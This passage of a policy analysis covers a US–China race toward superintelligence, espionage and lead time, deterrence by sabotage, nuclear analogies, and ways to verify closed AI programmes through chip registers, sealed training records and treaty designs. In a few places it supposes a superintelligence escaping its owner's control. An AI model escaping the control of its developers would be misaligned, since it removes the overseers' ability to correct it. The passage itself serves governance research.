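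Rivals might instead steal the results. Security tight enough to stop them would protect the lead but give them more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see three ways out for the United States, none of them promising. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no race to win. It might deceive them about its progress, but that would be hard with a project so large. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the American lead would be too small to leave time for safety.

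*Superintelligence Strategy* makes much the same prediction and uses it to propose an arrangement, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, that is meant to be stable. Each power would know that the others could spoil any attempt at dominance, first by spying and tampering with training, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. Burying a data centre for protection would make it take three to five times as long to build. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

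There is little evidence that rivals would attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never did so, and it never attacked the Soviet programme. In both cases the weaker side built its bomb. A rival therefore seems more likely to speed up its own programme than to bomb a data centre. The nuclear record is less reassuring if superintelligence would be more decisive than an early atomic bomb, as advocates of racing claim.

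### Would states prefer restraint?

Katzke and Futerman think governments would rather hold back if they believed their rivals would too. They illustrate this with invented payoffs. If both sides hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. A state then does better to hold back if

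10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. On these numbers, inspectors would not have to be very good, because even weak evidence of the other side's restraint would be enough.

The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, p would have to exceed 50%. If it were worth more than 10, each side would race regardless of what it expected the other to do. Katzke and Futerman give winning alone a low value because the winner might lose control of its system, or a few officials might use it to take over the country. Aschenbrenner values it much more highly. Their dispute is therefore mostly about how dangerous superintelligence would be to its owner, and better inspection would not settle that.

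In their other example, a government could race while fully aware of the danger. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance that their own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back, with a result they consider just as bad. A government that cares only about national survival will go ahead. An agreement that brought the Chinese risk below 10% would reverse the decision, even if the government still cared only about national survival.

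*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes such a struggle more likely. This seems fair, but Chinese officials would have reasons to compete even if no American had written about a race.

### How long would the lead last?

Aschenbrenner's plan needs a lead of a year or more, and espionage could eliminate most of it. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The Soviets received a summary of the main British report on the bomb in September 1941, at about the same time as American scientists. By 1944 the head of their project was reviewing batches of stolen documents that ran to some 3,000 pages.

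Ord estimates that even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, key ideas about AI would reach rivals between two months and two years after a breakthrough. He concludes that developers cannot postpone safety research until they are ahead, since they may have almost no time left to do it. He admits that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, including many Western sympathisers who spied for their beliefs rather than for money, but he suspects that a belief in open technology could motivate leaks today.

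Even with the ideas for a bomb, the Soviet Union still had to build the reactors and plants. A country that stole an AI company's methods would similarly need enough advanced chips to use them. Export controls on chips might therefore preserve a lead that secrecy could not. They would do less against the theft of a finished model, because the thief would need only enough chips to run it, not to train it.

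A lead also helps only if the leader is willing to slow down and use the time for safety work. A government that had justified its programme by the need to beat China would find it awkward to announce a pause when it was close to winning.

### What could a rival see?

Rivals would probably notice a large closed programme. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that the names of prominent physicists had disappeared from the journals, and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb. An AI project on the same scale would also need huge data centres, a lot of electricity and a steady supply of chips. Katzke and Futerman find this encouraging, because the same features that make such a project hard to hide also make a ban on it easier to check.

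But a satellite image of a data centre does not show what its computers are doing. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a British AI safety group, warn that a developer could use its most capable systems to speed up its own research long before releasing them. Outsiders might learn of this only when the developer was far ahead. A foreign government would know that the programme existed and roughly how big it was, but not whether success was two weeks or two years away, so it would have to plan for the worse case.

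This uncertainty weakens deterrence as well as trust. Under the scheme in *Superintelligence Strategy*, states sabotage only the projects that threaten them, so they need to recognise those projects in time. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat of sabotage will push developers to accept inspection, but it might equally push them to hide more.

Revealing progress also has a drawback. Ord compares a government deciding whether to fund the bomb to a bidder in an auction where the losers also pay, because a failed effort would have wasted everything spent on it. Hiroshima removed much of that risk by proving that a bomb was possible. An AI developer might have the same effect by proving that a dangerous new capability was possible. It could still let outsiders confirm that it was not, for example, training a larger model, without demonstrating everything its systems could do.

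### Could the leader promise to share?

Aschenbrenner wanted to make China an offer once American victory was certain. The offer would be hardest to believe then, because nothing could force the United States to keep its word. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment would be enough when a state's survival depends on it. Chinese officials could also read American descriptions of the goal. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of democracies using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

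Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), reviewed by Hatz, draw a similar lesson from the Baruch Plan. They think the Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. Stalin had other reasons for refusing, but this objection was sincere enough that any American offer on AI would have to address it.

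Recent American policy gives even allies reason for doubt. The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 placed almost no restrictions on a few close allies. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), by May the Trump administration intended to repeal the rule before it took effect. The directive of June 2026 cut allies off from Anthropic's newest models overnight. The Quebec Agreement is also an unfortunate precedent, since Congress made most of the promised exchange illegal within three years of the signing.

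Allies have some means of holding Washington to its promises. O'Keefe notes that a single Dutch company makes the machines needed for advanced chips, a Taiwanese company makes 90% of advanced AI chips, and Japan, South Korea, Germany and Britain supply other essential parts. He suggests formal procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of more powerful members. A promise to the Netherlands is therefore more credible than a promise to China, which has no such place in the supply chain. Because a promise is more credible when the recipient has leverage, China would do better to bargain early, while it can still compete, than to wait for Aschenbrenner's offer.

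### Would domestic politics allow it?

The leader would have to withhold the technology until others accepted limits, and then release it. American politics makes both steps difficult. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) interviewed dozens of officials, company staff and academics and found an influential camp, particularly in national security, that wanted to keep the most powerful AI among a handful of close allies. This camp would resist releasing much to anyone else. Withholding is difficult because companies want to sell. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls have departed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

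Turning AI into a government programme could make a later agreement harder to carry out. O'Keefe thinks his plan would probably work best if private companies did most frontier development, because governments regulate companies more willingly than they regulate themselves. Limiting a secret programme also means taking something away from the army or intelligence agency that depends on it. The Soviet biological programme shows how long such an institution can resist limits.

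Some writers have tried to design a programme that its own government could stop. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes danger thresholds at which work would halt, protected channels for staff to report problems, and a board of technical experts empowered by Congress to block the training of a new model. If the board worked, a President who promised a foreign government a pause would at least have a legal way to carry it out.

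### One Western project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single programme with several competing ones. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI with roughly human-level abilities. Forethought, a research group, considers three main effects:

- **Racing.** Companies in the West would no longer race each other, and pooling their chips could lengthen the lead over China. But China might pool its own chips in response, and a large bureaucracy might innovate less.
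- **Security.** One project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with. It would also be a more tempting target, so it might face attacks that were earlier and more serious.
- **Power.** No competitor would have the knowledge and the motive to expose misconduct. Other countries and the public would probably get worse access to advanced AI, because nobody would have to compete for customers.

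Forethought is very unsure, but its best guess is that a single AI project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. It doubts that written limits would restrain the project once it became powerful enough to ignore them.

The comparison does not directly cover later agreements, where the effects are also mixed. A government with only one programme would have fewer developers to restrain. But foreigners have many more ways to learn about a country's AI development when several companies hire from one another, publish some of their research and criticise each other's products. A single secret project would remove most of these sources of information.

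### What the nuclear comparison can support

Much of this debate borrows from nuclear history, and Hatz's review helps clarify how far the comparison is useful. She finds that it often works best when nobody tries to copy a nuclear institution. It provides concepts such as deterrence and cautionary examples of failed plans, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because governments once took similar ones seriously. A difference between the two technologies can also be informative if it shows that a nuclear solution would not work for AI.

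Four differences matter most for a closed lead:

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Effect on a later agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies | Governments must bring their companies along, but can regulate them |
| Civilian use | Fairly narrow | Throughout the economy | Excluded countries lose more, and inspectors may see more trade secrets |
| Copying | Each bomb needs its own material | Anyone with the weights can copy them | Sharing and theft are both hard to reverse |
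| Danger threshold | 8 kg of plutonium for a first bomb, by the IAEA's measure | None that states agree on | Governments can dispute what a limit should cover |

Katzke and Futerman think civilian uses of AI need not prevent an agreement on superintelligence. They concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but think a superintelligence project would be distinguishable from ordinary AI work, and that no economy would depend on superintelligence before it was built. States could avoid exposing military secrets by keeping the largest training runs off computers that their armed forces use. They admit that this would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

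The lack of a shared danger threshold may be harder to overcome. The United States has a classified threshold and China's draft includes tests, but neither gives the two governments a common measure of when a model becomes dangerous. In 1945, by contrast, the bombing of Hiroshima showed governments what an atomic bomb could do.

Boudreaux and colleagues also argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed because by 1968 each superpower could destroy the other, so both gained from stopping the spread of weapons to anyone else. They expect no similar treaty on AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. On this account, a lead gained through a closed national programme would delay agreement until the rival caught up. The nuclear delay lasted about two decades before the two sides agreed. If superintelligence gave its first owner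 a permanent advantage, as the advocates of racing assume, the rival would never catch up, and the leader would have little reason to negotiate because it could dictate terms.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

Several proposals in 2026 were meant to avoid an AI race altogether. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought explored having governments develop AGI together, but it described most of the work as unfinished and did not plan to continue it.

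Amodei, who two years earlier had wanted democracies to use AI for military superiority, made the call that drew the most attention. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which he published in September 2026, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

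Embedded evaluators could see how a company uses its models internally while the weights stay secret, so they address the problem that Stix and her colleagues describe. They would be less useful to a foreign government, which would have no particular reason to believe evaluators admitted by an American company. The Chinese government, for example, would want to send its own evaluators or help choose them.

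## Verifying AI programmes developed in private

If China and the United States let each other's evaluators in, the evaluators could watch new work from the day they arrived, but most agreements would also depend on what each programme had done before then. The evaluators would need to know which chips and data centres each programme had, which training runs it had finished, which model weights it still held and which methods its staff had learned.

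| What inspectors need to know | Evidence they could still collect later | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Factory output, sales and customs records, counts on site | Smuggled chips and chips a country makes for itself |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity supply, building records | Small sites |
| Training runs completed | Power bills, computer logs, saved copies of models, interviews | Whether the logs are complete |
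| Weights held | The copies the developer declares | Whether other copies exist |
| Methods known | Papers, code, interviews | What staff remember but do not tell |

### Why past training is hard to check

Inspectors could reconstruct most of the history of chips and data centres years later from records of ownership, purchases and electricity supply. Finished training runs would be much harder to verify because they leave no physical material to measure. In South Africa, inspectors could compare old records with uranium that still existed. They could not tell from examining a chip whether it had trained a secret model or answered customers' questions.

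Inspectors could still try to balance the books:

N × s × u × t = T + R + C

N is the number of chips, s is the top speed of each, u is the share of that speed they reach in practice, and t is the time they ran. On the right, T is the computing used for declared training, R is research experiments and C is work for customers. For example, a company with 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation, would perform about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in two years. A secret run of 10^26 FLOP would be only 4% of that, and the company could record it as experiments. Plutonium is easier to keep track of than computing records, yet the American plutonium accounts were out by 2.5%.

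Model weights are even harder to account for. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive, so inspectors could not rule out another copy even if a developer destroyed every one it had declared. Even an honest developer may not know who else has a copy. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in September 2024, no AI company then had security that would probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees from stealing weights. Companies have had good reason to improve their security since, but doing so would not recover weights stolen earlier.

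A state can't hand back methods either, since its researchers would remember what had worked.

### Counting the chips

Most verification proposals start by tracking advanced chips. Manufacturers would give each chip a unique serial number and report its first buyer. Sellers would report every later transfer, owners would report the chip's location, and auditors would visit a random sample of sites to check the serial numbers.

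The chip industry is unusually suited to verification. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* points out that each item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The sales records of a few companies would cover most of the advanced chips ever sold.

A register of new chips depends more on laws and cooperation than on new technology. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that some of its proposed mechanisms are not ready to use, mainly those that would change the chips themselves.

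Finding chips that are already in use would take more investigation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that police and intelligence agencies combine sales records with compulsory reports, power monitoring, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from an earlier MIRI list, so the two papers are not independent evidence that chip tracking would work.

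Foreign sales records would also miss chips that China makes for itself, and American export controls encourage it to make more. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, saw few Chinese orders for the Nvidia chips that China is still allowed to buy. He said China was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Trump acknowledged this effect of export controls on the same day, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026): "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." Controls that preserve an American lead may therefore make a later register less complete.

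### If 3% of the chips were missing

An illustrative calculation shows how much a small gap in a register could matter. Suppose a country has one million advanced chips and inspectors cannot account for 3% of them. At 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilisation, those 30,000 chips could perform, in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds),

30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 9 × 10^25 FLOP

*Domestic frontier AI regulation* puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate. The missing chips could perform more than four times as much computation. With about another week, they would pass 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in China's draft export rules.

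The calculation leaves out several factors. Some chips may be missing because they broke or because companies kept poor records, not because anyone hid them. A secret project would also need data, skilled staff and fast connections between the chips, and chips scattered over many sites would work more slowly. GPT-4 is far behind the best models of 2026, so four times its computing power might not produce anything dangerous. But training methods improve each year, so developers can achieve more with the same computing power. The hidden chips could also run copies of a model that someone had already trained or stolen, without a new training run.

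A gap in the register also matters more when the limit on training is lower. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. The 30,000 chips would reach that limit in less than a day, and about 320 chips could reach it in 90 days. A register would have to be accurate to about 0.03% to rule out the 90-day run.

Satellite images and electricity records could help find a large hidden site. Analysts would look for buildings with heavy cooling equipment and new power lines, then estimate the number of chips by dividing the site's electricity use by the amount each chip needs. An H100 chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so 30,000 would need about 42 megawatts. A site of that size would be fairly hard to hide, and the method needs little new technology because governments already use satellites to check arms agreements. A site with 320 chips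 would be harder to find because it would need less than half a megawatt, about as much as a large supermarket. That many chips would have cost only about $10 million in 2025.

### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors at a declared data centre would first want to know whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues think checking this will probably require continuous physical access at first. They hope to develop tamper-resistant devices on the chips later, which would allow fewer inspections.

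*Domestic frontier AI regulation* describes a less intrusive check, which it credits to Yonadav Shavit's work in 2023. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to chips at random. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing. The check works only for chips on the register, since the auditor cannot send a puzzle to an undeclared chip.

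Al Ramiah and colleagues also discuss chips that would enforce a limit themselves. A chip might stop after a set number of operations, need a new licence to continue, or connect only to a fixed group of other chips. Such changes are the furthest from use, and they would not affect the millions of ordinary chips that companies already own.

Physical access to a data centre is a bigger risk than access to a centrifuge plant, where operators could cover the machines before inspectors walked through. An inspector who saw a rotor would still have to learn how to build one, but a copy of a model's weights is the finished product. Companies and armed forces would therefore have good reason to insist on checks that keep inspectors and their equipment away from the weights.

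### Sealed records and mathematical proofs

A developer could also keep a record of its training that nobody reads until there is an agreement. During a run, it would regularly save the weights, the order of the training data and the settings, and deposit a cryptographic hash of each with an outside body. Years later, inspectors would pick a few stretches of the run at random. The developer would repeat them on a computer that both sides trusted, and the inspectors would compare the results with the saved copies.

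Suppose a developer divides a training run into 10,000 stretches and fakes 5% of them. Inspectors who check 60 stretches at random have about a 95% chance of catching at least one fake, and the developer has to repeat only 0.6% of the training. The inspectors could do this without taking the weights away.

Much of the technology for verifying past training runs already exists. Developers save copies of a model during training in case the computers crash, and hashing is routine. The main technical problem is that chips do not always carry out operations in the same order, so small rounding errors prevent an exact match when training is repeated. Inspectors would have to agree on how much difference to tolerate. The hashes must also remain secure until they are checked. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House repeated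 its assessment in December that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. That is reassuring for now, but an agreement might come twenty years after a training run.

A developer that kept no records of its past training cannot seal them now, but it could seal whatever material it still has, which would at least stop it from changing its account later. A company could start sealing records of new training at once and at little cost, without waiting for its government to negotiate or showing anything to a rival. Sealed records would still prove only that the declared runs took place as described. Inspectors would also need the chip count to judge whether the company had enough computing capacity for an undeclared run.

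In principle, a zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove a claim about a model without showing anyone the weights, even on a trusted computer. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, runs a computation and produces a short proof that a model with that hash gave that result. Outsiders can check the proof themselves and could confirm, for example, that the model a company is selling is the same one that passed a safety test.

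Proving that a computation was done as claimed takes far more computing than the computation itself. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang could prove one calculation by a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That might be tolerable for an occasional test, but proving a whole training run is much further off. In the same year, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a network with 10 million parameters, and the largest models have trillions of parameters and train for many thousands of steps. The methods have probably improved since, but they would have to improve enormously to cover a frontier training run.

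*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) raises the more basic objection that no inspection can yet establish what harm an AI system will do. Nuclear inspectors measure physical things, such as the neutrons from a missile's warheads, and experts on both sides can check the result. Research that tries to explain an AI model's inner workings in human terms is not mature enough to persuade all the experts. The objection is strong against a treaty that bans dangerous behaviour, but weaker against one that limits chips or computing power, which inspectors can measure. A treaty with those limits would rely on computing power as a rough guide to danger.

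### Two treaty designs

Scher and colleagues propose a halt led by the United States and China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* instead proposes a staged plan to build up an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA, with a separate agreement on chips.

| | Draft superintelligence agreement | Staged "IAEA for AI" |
|---|---|---|
| First members | United States and China | Mainly American allies, through their AI safety institutes |
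| Limit on training | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; approval and monitoring from 10^22 | Extra scrutiny from 10^26, rising over time |
| Chips | No more than 16 H100s or their equivalent outside monitored sites | A register and custody records, then new features on chips |
| Inspection | Continuous physical access at first | Model tests and usage reports; trial inspections in the final phase |
| Reasons to join | Less risk from superintelligence, access to AI infrastructure, pressure on those who refuse | Access to advanced chips |

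Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China will not trust each other, so each would do its own checking as well as relying on a joint technical body. The agreement would stop new training above the limit but let people keep using current AI, even though some widely used models were trained with four or five times the permitted computing power. Inspectors would therefore need a nearly complete count of chips, but they would not have to reconstruct everything each side had trained before. Undisclosed past training would matter most if one side had already built a dangerous model and kept it hidden.

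The limit is 16 chips because 16 H100s at 40% utilisation would take about 18 days to reach the level that needs approval and about five years to reach the banned level. But by the same calculation, someone could break the agreement with a few hundred hidden chips.

The staged plan could tolerate much larger errors. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips, a hundred times the number that matters under the stricter agreement. The plan would also be easier to start, because companies would first have to report planned runs to their own governments, and allies would then compare results. But it does less to address a rival's past training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of its plan for a joint Western project, by which time a closed Chinese or American programme might have several more years of unrecorded training behind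 it.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead. They accept both because they think a race to superintelligence could cause human extinction. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* puts more emphasis on protecting trade secrets, proposing anonymous usage reports and puzzles that reveal nothing about the work. Its safety tests might still require access to the weights, which companies would least like to give.

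Both designs also depend on large training runs continuing to need huge numbers of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect better methods to outdate any fixed limit, and suggest that experts lower it when models reach the same performance with less computing. Each reduction would mean having to find a smaller number of hidden chips, so a baseline that was good enough when the parties signed might be inadequate five years later.

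Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for the agreement they propose. They think a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so they want China included from the start.

### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026, before Xi Jinping visited Washington, Bessent met the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, in New York. War on the Rocks (2026) recounts that American officials proposed a dialogue for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency".

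After the summit, each government published its own account, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two accounts otherwise largely matched. Officials would discuss risks and benefits, hold their next exchange by November and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

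The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent expected the two countries to use their next summit, in Shenzhen, to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. This could have helped with later verification by moving them towards a shared measure of how dangerous a model is, which they lack.

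Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on remote computing took effect. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ found no details of their contents or of when negotiations would begin. It is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange due by November.

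The United States and China announced no way to verify their promise to keep humans in charge of military AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that they have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. Even with clear definitions, checking the promise would be difficult. An inspector would have to examine commanders' software and how they use it in a crisis, both of which are among the things armies most want to hide.

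War on the Rocks describes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid accidents without limiting what they can build. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. It led to permanent Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987. Undisclosed past work hardly hinders such measures, because each side reports only new incidents. But they are easy to abandon, as Russia showed in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement.

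### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI's September offer to admit outside evaluators could do more for verification than the summits have done so far, because the evaluators would be where the training happens. Depending on the terms, they could see which training runs were under way, how staff used unreleased models and whether internal records matched each company's public statements. Much of this would be hard to reconstruct later.

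The companies' commitments to the White House are more definite but narrower. On 3 December, officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to discuss the accord the companies had signed in September. CNA reports that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December. They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired by the company may see much less than an evaluator who works inside it every day, and has an incentive to please the company to keep it as a client.

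Neither arrangement gives another state a right to see anything. A foreign government might learn from published findings that a company had followed its own safety rules, but not how many chips it had or what it had trained in previous years. The evaluators could be more useful if they also deposited hashes of their notes and the company's training records with a neutral body. Under a later agreement, foreign inspectors could then check that nobody had altered the records. China would probably have to start keeping similar records for this to help both sides, and no Chinese company has signed the White House accord.
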